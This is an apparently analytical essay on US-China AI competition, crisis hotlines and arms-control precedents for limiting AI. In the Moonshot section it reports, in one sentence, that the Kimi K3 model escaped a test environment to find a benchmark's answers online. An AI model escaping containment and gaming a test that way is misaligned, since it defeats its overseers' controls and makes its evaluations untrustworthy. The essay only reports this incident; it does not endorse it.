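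Trump signed a scaled-back version of the AI order on 2 June, with 30 days for testing instead of 90 (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Rivalry with China thus seems to have left American testers with up to 60 fewer days per model, though the review was voluntary and some companies might not have offered the full 90. Trump also mentioned jobs and said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, so China may not have been the only reason for the change.

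The same government soon held back its own leading companies. Later in June, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Fear of losing the lead can delay or weaken a safeguard, but it did not stop Washington from intervening.

Some critics think the race is mainly an excuse. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use it to justify removing rules they already disliked. For example, in comments on the American government's plans for AI policy, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* also describes the idea of a race as central to the Trump administration's deregulation. If these critics are right, talks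 with Beijing might not bring the rules back, because opponents of the rules would find another argument. But Trump seems to find the China argument persuasive, and a deal would weaken it.

Abiri also doubts that a country gains much by dropping the rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so any advantage from deregulation may soon disappear. A short-lived lead is worth less, and in the first game, once the value of leading falls from 10 to 8, a country has no reason to skip tests if the other still runs them.

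Companies have also changed their promises because of rivals. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

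The new policy's argument resembles the game above. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's claim that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The responsible developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models.

Anthropic publicly gave up its most demanding safety commitment, even though it had built much of its reputation on such commitments. This is strong evidence that rivalry can lead companies to weaken their safety promises, although a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that also helps its business. The decision does not show that Anthropic released a model it would otherwise have held back.

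### Restraint in the middle of the race

Moonshot, a Beijing company, deliberately made its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. It announced the open-weight model in October 2026. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

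Because of the cuts, Moonshot also lost first place to a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, whose open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Moonshot could have beaten that score, so this is a clear case of a developer choosing to give up a capability during the race, even though no agreement with Washington required it.

But Moonshot AI gave up little. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. Even with the cuts, it can compete for ordinary customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

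Moonshot also had its own reasons to look careful. Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the announcement to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. A company will give up a capability that attracts this kind of attention more readily than one its customers want.

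On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no incident had forced the decision.

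Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a six-week delay would be about an eighth of the lead or more. But the research continued, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

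A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages during the delay. No public information rules this out. Even if the delay barely slows progress, it can still reduce the risk of theft if Anthropic uses the time to put security in place before the new model exists. The delay is therefore better evidence of how carefully Anthropic guards its models than of its willingness to fall behind.

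China's experience is a better test of the fear that regulating AI makes a country fall behind its rivals. It has issued more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI since 2021, far more than the United States. Under its 2023 rules, developers must ask a model thousands of sensitive questions before release, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

The rules slowed companies at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But over the following years, China largely caught up with the United States. Sheehan does not think regulation caused this. He credits researchers, money and computing power, along with narrow rules that officials could revise quickly as they learned more about the technology.

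This is good evidence against Trump's reason for cancelling the first order, since even the 90-day version would have required much less of developers than China's rules do. It is weaker evidence that rivalry doesn't make AI less safe, because the Chinese tests mostly concern political content. Nobody knows how a rule that delayed China's strongest models for months would have affected its progress.

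### Rivals at home

The companies' accounts suggest that much of the pressure comes from competitors in the same country. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a smaller gap than the one he sees between them and China. If Anthropic's nearest American competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. In his September essay, Amodei also blamed "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing for the same customers.

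The formal models support this objection because they represent a race between teams, not countries. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and every capability public, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. A deal that only reassured the two governments about each other would leave all five teams racing.

Competition between companies can also improve safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This probably works best for measures that require little sacrifice. Such competition did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

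A US law could restrain all American AI companies at once, without China's agreement. Many of them seem willing. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed him within a day, according to Parekh, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented. Trump refused, citing the US lead over China. So even if most of the pressure on companies comes from rivals at home, rivalry between the two countries makes it harder for the government to relieve that pressure.

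The objection is therefore strongest against a crisis channel or an exchange of test methods, because neither changes what companies gain by hurrying. It is weaker against a mutual limit on training, which each government would have to enforce on every company in its territory. OpenAI could then slow down without falling behind Anthropic, and Moonshot could do so without falling behind DeepSeek.

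Lifland thinks domestic rules will not be enough, because making the most powerful AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause might persuade a doubtful rival to stop too if the race is an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would use it to take the lead.

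## Do crisis channels work when they are needed?

Some AI accidents will happen, however rivalry affects their number. The United States has set up crisis channels with both of its main nuclear rivals, Russia and China. Leaders in Washington and Moscow used theirs in several crises. Beijing has left calls unanswered more than once, and it suspended most senior military contacts for about fifteen months after August 2022.

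### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

On 26 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev sent John F. Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the Cuban missile crisis. The full text took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second message with harsher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one to answer.

The two governments agreed on the hotline the following June. They chose a teletype link over a telephone because written text gave translators time and reduced the risk of a misheard remark. Operators tested it every hour so that a fault would not go unnoticed until a crisis.

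Ruhl lists the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan among the crises in which leaders used the hotline to try to reduce tensions. One of the 1967 messages is the closest Cold War parallel to an AI incident notice. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake, and an American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American attack on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

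Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance. A hotline delivers a message quickly, but the recipient still has to decide whether it is true. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter sent a protest about Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops in, but Carter did not believe him.

Ruhl cautions that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can know how past crises would have gone without the hotline. The secrecy may also distort comparisons between countries. American officials have often complained in public about calls that China did not take, but they have less reason to publicise the calls it did take.

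### Rules for ships that met every day

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other around the world's oceans, and their captains often tried to frighten one another off. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required a ship shadowing another to stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and required ships to keep clear of the other navy's formations. It also barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships or shining searchlights at their bridges, and barred pilots from staging mock attacks or performing stunts overhead.

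Captains also received a set of signals, sent by flag, light or radio, to tell the other side what they were about to do, such as launch aircraft. Each navy had to give three to five days' warning of exercises that might endanger ships or planes. The negotiators could not agree on a minimum distance between ships, so the agreement set none and left a good deal to the captains' judgement.

When something went wrong, the offended navy complained through a naval attaché instead of protesting publicly. Officers from both navies met once a year to review the cases. They kept meeting in the early 1980s, after the invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts.

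The figures usually cited show serious incidents falling from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. It is hard to say how much of that fall the agreement caused, because the two governments signed it during a general thaw, when their captains probably had less reason to harass each other. The agreement also did not settle disputes over where ships could go. In February 1988 two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed.

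Still, any arrangement for drones would need something like the annual review, where professionals who expected to meet again the next year discussed violations.

### Routine notices

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff there send and receive notices in fixed formats around the clock, mostly about planned missile launches, inspections and movements of weapons. Leaders kept the hotline for emergencies.

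Under the New START treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices in the twelve years before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, or nearly six a day. Staff who handle that many messages notice a broken link or an unclear form long before it matters. The practice also proved fairly durable. Russia stopped sending the treaty's notices but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement, even though it was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

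The centres have already handled something close to an AI incident. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for notices about dangerous activity on computer networks, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh want to keep accusations of this kind off an AI crisis line.

### The US-China record

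The American and Chinese militaries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998 to prevent collisions at sea and in the air. It provided for meetings but contained no rules for how ships and aircraft should manoeuvre. The two countries set up a hotline between their capitals the same year and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the hotline went unanswered in two early crises. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which Washington called a mistake. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* says the collision showed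 the limits of the maritime agreement signed only three years earlier.

| Date | What happened | What became of the contact |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | The embassy bombing in Belgrade | Calls unanswered. The presidents spoke about a week later |
| April 2001 | The collision near Hainan | Calls unanswered. American diplomats waited around twelve hours for a meeting |
| Late 2020 | Chinese officers feared a surprise American attack | The American military chief reportedly reassured his counterpart by telephone |
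| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China cancelled three military dialogues, and the defence link fell silent |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call |
| November 2024 | A dispute over arms sales to Taiwan | China's defence minister declined a meeting, but lower-level maritime talks took place |

In 2020, General Mark Milley learned that Chinese officers were seriously worried, and he reportedly told his counterpart that he would call before any attack. In this case, the Chinese side wanted information and got it through the line. Around the same time, according to South China Morning Post's *China-US tension*, a working group of officials from both militaries met on crisis communications and agreed that they needed ways to talk promptly in a crisis, regular contact to prevent one and a joint review afterwards.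 Less than two years later, China cut most of its military contacts with the United States.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore those contacts, but progress was slow. The defence ministers met in Singapore at the end of May 2024 for their first substantive face-to-face talks in 18 months. Teng and Abbugao (2024) reported that Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, expected calls between commanders in the region to resume "in the coming months". The first call took place that September, ten months after the presidents' agreement.

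That November, within days of the Lima meeting between Biden and Xi, the Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in a year. Yet officers from the two countries had held their annual maritime talks in Qingdao that month. Sim, in *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*, quotes the American side as saying the talks were meant to "clarify intent". Beijing seems to find it easier to refuse a high-profile meeting between ministers than talks between little-known officers.

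The lower-level talks have since survived a harder test, a dispute over arms sales to Taiwan. In mid-December 2025 American and Chinese officials held their nineteenth round of defence policy talks in Washington. The lead American official supported "a wider range" of military communications, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Within days Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. Beijing responded with sanctions and large exercises around the island, but the maritime working group still met in Hawaii the following May.

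The annual maritime session is now held regularly. It took place in Hawaii on 18–20 November 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *China, US militaries maintain working-level contact*) and in Shanghai on the same dates a year later. This regularity supports Godek and Elmgren's choice of the session as a model for an AI dialogue. But China suspended these meetings too in 2022, so a serious enough dispute can still stop them.

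Some technical notices have worked better. For years NASA told the Chinese when it expected an American and a Chinese satellite to pass dangerously close, and offered to move its own. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who works on space safety at NASA, said that China's space agency had for the first time sent such a warning and offered to move its satellite. China also gave Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, two months after it had suspended arms control talks in a dispute over Taiwan.

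Messages like these don't require either side to concede anything, and the sender is usually protecting its own property. An AI notice about a security flaw would be similar. A notice admitting that a company had lost control of its model would be more embarrassing, and China has no comparable record of sending that kind of notice.

### Dangerous flights before and after November 2023

Pentagon figures seem to offer a test of whether military contacts prevent accidents. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That is between seven and eight a month. That same month, a Chinese fighter came within about ten feet of an American bomber at night.

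After the presidents met in November 2023, American officials reported a clear drop in risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft. The Pentagon's next annual report on the Chinese military also described fewer of them, but gave no total to compare with the 180. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the drop was, or whether American aircraft flew fewer patrols.

The order of events suggests that restoring contacts did not cause the drop, although the two coincided. The two-year count begins in autumn 2021, almost a year before China cut the dialogues, and in June 2022 Austin was already complaining publicly about a rise in dangerous intercepts. The drop came soon after the summit, months before the maritime officers met again or the regional commanders spoke. When Dong refused to meet Austin a year later, no similar surge followed.

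Chinese forces were also selective, becoming more careful around Americans while remaining rough with US allies. In May 2024 a Chinese fighter dropped flares in the path of an Australian navy helicopter. In June Chinese coastguards rammed and boarded Philippine boats, and a sailor lost his thumb in the clash. An order from the top would explain this difference in treatment, but better communication with Americans would not.

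The most likely explanation is that Xi decided to calm the relationship, which led to both the safer flying and the reopened channels. If so, the figures are weak evidence of whether a channel works. They also show that Chinese commanders can make their pilots fly safely when they want to. Pilots had known the 2014 rules for such encounters throughout the years of unsafe flying.

### Why Beijing did not answer

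People who have studied the silences offer three explanations. The simplest is political punishment, in which China treats contact as a favour and withdraws it to show anger. Chinese officials have come close to saying this. After the balloon incident, the defence ministry said it had refused the call because Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere". In November 2024 it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan for the cancelled meeting.

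ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written by a veteran American diplomat, points out that the cuts of August 2022 also covered law enforcement and climate change. Five of the eight contacts that Beijing ended or suspended that month, during the worst recent quarrel, were civilian. This weakens the argument for placing an AI line in civilian ministries, though the line may still be a little safer there.

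Washington has used the same tactic. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing over the balloon. But American officials kept asking for military calls, so the two governments treated crisis contact differently.

Another explanation is that the officer who receives the call has no authority to say anything. Chinese officers answer to the Communist Party's leaders, who may need hours or days to agree on what happened and what position to take. An officer who explains the incident before they agree risks contradicting them. In 2001 the leadership also had to rely on the navy's account of the collision, and the navy had a strong incentive to blame the Americans.

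The defence link's rule of 48 hours' notice fits this explanation, since it gives the Chinese side time to write and clear a script. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. That sounds more like nobody was on duty than a deliberate snub, though a government that cared about the line would have staffed it.

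Some analysts think Beijing stays silent on purpose because uncertainty makes American commanders more careful. This follows from the Chinese objection that guardrails near China's coast mainly help the American forces operating there. The theory may explain why China has been slow to accept detailed procedures for air and sea encounters. It is a poor explanation for China's silence after the Belgrade embassy bombing, because that silence could not keep American patrols away from China. Chinese state media now also publish experts who favour hotlines. One of them, Song Zhongping, said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that improving hotlines would help keep the peace in the region.

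These explanations can all be partly true, but the length of each silence helps to tell them apart. The twelve-hour delay in 2001 is about what one would expect if officials were waiting for instructions. The fifteen-month closure after Pelosi's visit was too long for that, so it was almost certainly punishment.

### What each explanation predicts for an AI channel

Each explanation implies a different weakness in an AI line, and a different remedy.

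| Explanation | When an AI alert would go unanswered | What might help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political punishment | During a serious quarrel, however urgent the alert | A promise in advance to keep the line open in a dispute, and notices that Beijing itself finds useful | A prompt answer in the middle of a quarrel over Taiwan |
| Waiting for orders | In the first hours of any grave incident, even in friendly times | Standing permission for duty staff to acknowledge a notice and answer technical questions | Quick answers in unannounced drills |
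| Belief that uncertainty deters | When American drones or ships near China are involved | Keeping civilian accidents separate from military patrols | A Chinese request for detailed rules on drones near its coast |

Staff having to wait for orders is the easiest problem to fix, because the two governments could agree beforehand on what staff may do on their own. They could also test the arrangement easily. American staff could send a practice notice at three in the morning, Beijing time. A sensible technical question back within the hour would be better evidence that the channel works than any communiqué.

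Preventing a government from closing a channel as political punishment is harder, because it can break a promise to keep the line open as easily as it can close the line. A written notice would be less affected than a telephone call, which fails if nobody picks up. Chinese specialists could act on a notice even while their government officially refused to reply. The Americans would not know whether the notice had been believed, but it could still have prevented some of the damage.

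How much a delay matters depends on the accident. In the Australian Medicare breach, 48 hours' notice would have added about 2 percent to a delay of roughly 92 days. In Ruhl's example of a runaway AI system on the stock markets, even twelve hours would be far too long. In accidents that fast, companies and network operators would have to act first and let their governments explain afterwards.

The channel could also fail on the American side. Asia Society notes that the leaders of American agencies change every four years. A Chinese official who called about a runaway model in the first weeks of a new administration might find that nobody in Washington knew the line's purpose. Asia Society also warns that an agreement between presidents "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies are able to judge a model and follow up.

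### The military memorandum of 2026

The memorandum that the two militaries promised in September 2026 is meant to cover preventing crises as well as communicating during them, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News described China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum.

Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of their working group on the subject. When reporters asked about it on 13 November, a spokesman for China's defence ministry said that the two sides had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid misjudgement, but he did not mention a signing. Two days later the Russian magazine *Profil*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, said that the negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit but were moving slowly because of disagreements within the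 American administration. If the report is right, Beijing is not causing the delay this time.

The summit on 19 November produced no announcement. At a three-way meeting with the American and Russian leaders that day, Xi called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, according to Global Times. The maritime session in Shanghai ended the next day. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers reviewed the 2014 rules for encounters and exchanged ideas for 2027, but it does not mention the memorandum. In early December there was still no public evidence that anyone had signed it.

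The Miami meeting is an obvious occasion for a signing. The key details are whether the text shortens the 48-hour notice period, who may answer a call without asking permission, and whether either side may suspend the arrangement during a dispute. Covering uncrewed ships and aircraft would also help.

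## Have rivals kept limits on dangerous technology?

Hostile states have agreed to limits on nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons, and they have kept some of them. Keeping a limit is harder than signing a memorandum on crisis calls, because the government has to go without something that might help it win.

### Why agreements are rare

Rivals could often save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a *transparency-security trade-off*. A state can let inspectors in to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to win a war against their hosts.

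An agreement has to make cheating a bad bet. If one ignores the discount on future gains, their condition for this is:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that a cheating state would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of building them.

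In an invented example, λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, so the right side is 5. If spies and satellites give a τ of 0.2, the left side is 3.6 and the state will cheat. If inspectors raise τ to 0.5, the left side is 6 and the state will comply.

Inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting government would rather attack than keep the deal. Iraq obstructed inspections before the 2003 war even though it had no banned weapons to hide. Saddam Hussein feared, with reason, that the Americans would use visits to his palaces and security offices to help overthrow him. Washington took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and it could make the same mistake if China refused to let inspectors into a data centre.

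A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". China might object to a register of AI chips for the same reason if it has fewer than Americans think.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two features of a technology that affect inspection. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspection must be closer when the uses are hard to tell apart, and it is riskier when the technology is widely used, because inspectors see things unrelated to the agreement. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies in the study.

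| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few military uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| Many military uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: talks but no limits on building them |

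AI falls in the bottom right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Armies and companies use the same chips and train models in much the same way, and a company can quickly adapt a civilian model for military work. Copies cost almost nothing, so AI spreads into every kind of work. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges".

This forecast is based on other technologies. The study excluded anything that only improves a weapon without being one, such as a microprocessor, so it would probably have excluded AI in general. Technologies can also move from one category to another, as missiles did.

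A cap on all large training runs would avoid half the problem, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. But they would still see commercial and military secrets at the site, and both countries would lose the civilian benefits of stronger models. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It treats a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability as a separate case, where the trade-off might make an agreement harder but not impossible.

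### Five attempts

| Agreement | Bargain | Means of checking | Compliance | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international body would control atomic work, and the United States would then give up its bombs | Inspectors, with no veto over punishment | None, because it never began | The Soviet Union refused to support it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Air samples, listening stations and satellites | Good, apart from some leaks from underground tests | Still in force |
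| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | A five-year freeze on missile launchers, and strict limits on missile defences | Satellites, with a promise not to hide from them | Mostly good, but the Soviets built a banned radar | The freeze expired in 1977, and Washington left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | None beyond national intelligence | The Soviets broke it on a huge scale | Still in force |
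| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories until 2001 | Good for about twenty years | Washington accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019 |

The Baruch Plan is the best historical test of whether a frightened rival will accept limits. In June 1946 the United States alone had atomic bombs and had already used two. Its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, wanted international control first and American disarmament later, while Moscow wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs and knew how to build more.

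The Soviet Union instead continued its secret project and tested a bomb in 1949. Chris McGuire hopes that a wider American lead in AI will frighten Beijing into negotiating, but the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not have that effect on Stalin. He might have refused any terms, but those in the Baruch Plan were also hard for a weaker country to accept.

Negotiators of the test ban made more progress once they stopped trying to ban tests they could not verify. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive dust that aircraft could collect far away. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so Washington asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Moscow offered two or three. The final treaty left out underground tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms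 race. China did not sign, and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year.

### Why 1972 and not 1964

The United States proposed a missile freeze to the Soviet Union in 1964, but the two countries reached no agreement. Eight years later, they agreed to something similar in SALT I. Scholars have offered several explanations for the change, and which one is right matters for AI.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without inspectors. *Dual Use Deception*, which Vaynman co-wrote, puts more weight on a change in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence could see the main Soviet launch sites but could not tell the space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same rockets and pads. By 1971 it could tell them apart, because the military had moved its missiles into silos and civilian rockets had grown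 larger. Other scholars stress that the Soviets had nearly caught up by then.

All three changes happened in the same few years, so we cannot tell from this case which was essential. If satellites were essential, the United States and China should invest in ways to monitor data centres. If parity was essential, the narrow gap between their models helps the chances of a deal, and a wider American lead would hurt them.

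According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Washington and Beijing might likewise both want to keep the strongest AI away from everyone else, though Beijing presents itself as the champion of countries that lack it.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued more than one of them in the ABM Treaty. American negotiators were therefore partly seeking advantage, as McGuire says Chinese strategists do, but the treaty still lasted thirty years.

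SALT I also had a large gap because it froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. A cap on computing power would have the same problem, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI with the same amount of computing power.

### With and without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. The convention that followed let countries take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

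In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Governments later drafted rules to add inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while putting companies' secrets and its own defensive research at risk. This is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, and AI companies would probably make the same complaint.

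The INF negotiators also faced that problem and solved it. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about stealth technology and radar.

In the second round, the Americans asked for constant access to one Soviet factory. They devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a privately owned factory in Utah. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

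This is encouraging for people who want to build sealed computers that reveal only whether a training run broke a limit. But both engineers and Soviet leaders changed the outcome. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger from inspectors. The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what leaders believe, so Coe and Vaynman's theory explains past failures better than it predicts which talks will succeed.

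In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) says that verified agreements, along with some luck, arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), the think tank where Michaela Dodge works, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the arms control process that it avoids acting on violations. The end of the INF Treaty partly supports this. American officials believed Russia had begun testing a banned missile by 2008, but they didn't publicly accuse it until 2014, and the United States didn't leave the treaty until 2019.

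The Soviet radar is a counterexample. American satellites found it in 1983, President Ronald Reagan's administration protested, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. In that case Washington had good evidence and was willing to use it in public.

### The promise about stolen trade secrets

The closest precedent for a US-China limit on AI is a September 2015 agreement on hacking. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They did not restrict spying for national security. They also agreed to answer requests for help with investigations and to hold regular talks between ministers. The agreement did not provide for inspectors or set a penalty for violations.

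Xi agreed under pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers in 2014 with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before his visit American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions.

The best-known evidence on compliance came from FireEye, an American security company. In June 2016 it published a study of 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The monthly number of intrusions had fallen by about 90 percent, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents reached their agreement.

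People have explained the fall in several ways:

- The criminal charges and the threat of sanctions made theft more costly. This fits the timing, and the promise may then have recorded a decision that Beijing was already making.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it harder for officers to steal secrets for private customers. That also fits a fall that began before the promise.
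- The hackers became more careful. FireEye could count only what it found, and much of the work later passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding.

The promise probably had some effect of its own, because it gave Xi a reason to make agencies follow a rule he had publicly accepted. FireEye's figures are not enough to separate that effect from the others.

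The restraint did not last. In April 2017 researchers described a large Chinese campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer networks. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was breaking the promise, and the Justice Department charged two men with taking part in that campaign on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The trade war had made relations much worse by then, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the campaign began before the first tariffs.

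A promise not to use AI against power grids or hospitals would have the same strengths and weaknesses. Victims could collect evidence from their own computers, so neither country would have to open its laboratories. But a government could deny responsibility, and a patient attacker might hide inside a network for years before doing damage. The 2015 record suggests that such a promise can help for two or three years while both leaders want good relations and the threatened penalty is believable.

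### China and nuclear limits

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. According to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026), China argues that its arsenal is too far behind those of the United States and Russia for it to join arms talks. It has traditionally asked those two countries to make deep cuts first.

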